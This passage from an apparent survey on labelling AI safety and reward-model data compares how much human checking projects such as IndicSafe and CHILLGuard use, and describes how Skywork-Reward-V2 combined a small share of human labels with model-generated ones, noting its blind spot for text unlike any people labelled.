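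Other safety projects vary widely in how much output people check. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared its LLM judges with three people on 80 samples, while *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual annotators label 3,000 outputs, or 5% of the total. If a judge agrees with people 90% of the time, a sample of 80 gives a range of about 83% to 97%, and a sample of 3,000 narrows it to between 89% and 91%. The larger sample also has enough items to compare languages.

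Even a high rate of agreement with human labels can leave many errors in a large dataset. *CHILLGuard* (2026) reports that labels from a panel of models matched the human consensus 86.4% of the time, and describes this as close to the reliability of human experts. If the same rate applies to all 405,007 samples in its training set, about 55,000 have labels that differ from the human consensus.

### When models supply nearly all the labels

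In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) went much further in replacing human labels. They collected 40 million pairs of chatbot answers from public sources, each with the better answer marked, and kept 26 million to train reward models. People took part only in the first stage, where they labelled some of the roughly one million pairs it produced, so human labels cover less than 4% of the final data.

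The researchers used these labels in three ways.

1. *To test the reward model.* People followed a strict procedure, with web searches for factual claims. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The reward model trained on labels from language models, and the human labels showed where it was wrong.
2. *To decide what to label next.* For each human-labelled pair that the reward model got wrong, the system looked for eight similar pairs. For a pair it got right with probability p, the number was 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A correct but hesitant answer, with p at 0.6, led to four more pairs, and a confident one, with p at 0.99, to one.
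3. *To guide the LLM judges.* When language models labelled a new pair, their prompt included similar pairs that people had already labelled. Several models voted, which reduced the influence of any single one.

After eight rounds of this, the second stage ran without people. It kept existing labels when the reward model's predictions matched them with high confidence, and used language models to check other labels. It also used a separate reward model, trained only on human-verified data, to help select which pairs to keep.

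The best of the new reward models, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed every other open reward model of the time on all seven benchmarks the researchers used. Their experiments also indicated that the human labels and the careful procedure contributed to this result, as did the amount of data.

This design gets far more out of each human label than a filter that trains on the labels once. Its weak point is text unlike anything people labelled in the first stage. The system looks for more examples near its known mistakes, so nothing directs it to text where no person has found a mistake yet. If the reward model is confidently wrong about such text, the second stage keeps the wrong label. Benchmarks might not reveal these errors, because they test the finished model on their own questions. Checking a random sample of the second stage's pairs would reveal them. If a sample of 3,000 contained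 no errors, the estimated error rate would be below about 0.1%, whether the dataset held one million pairs or 26 million.
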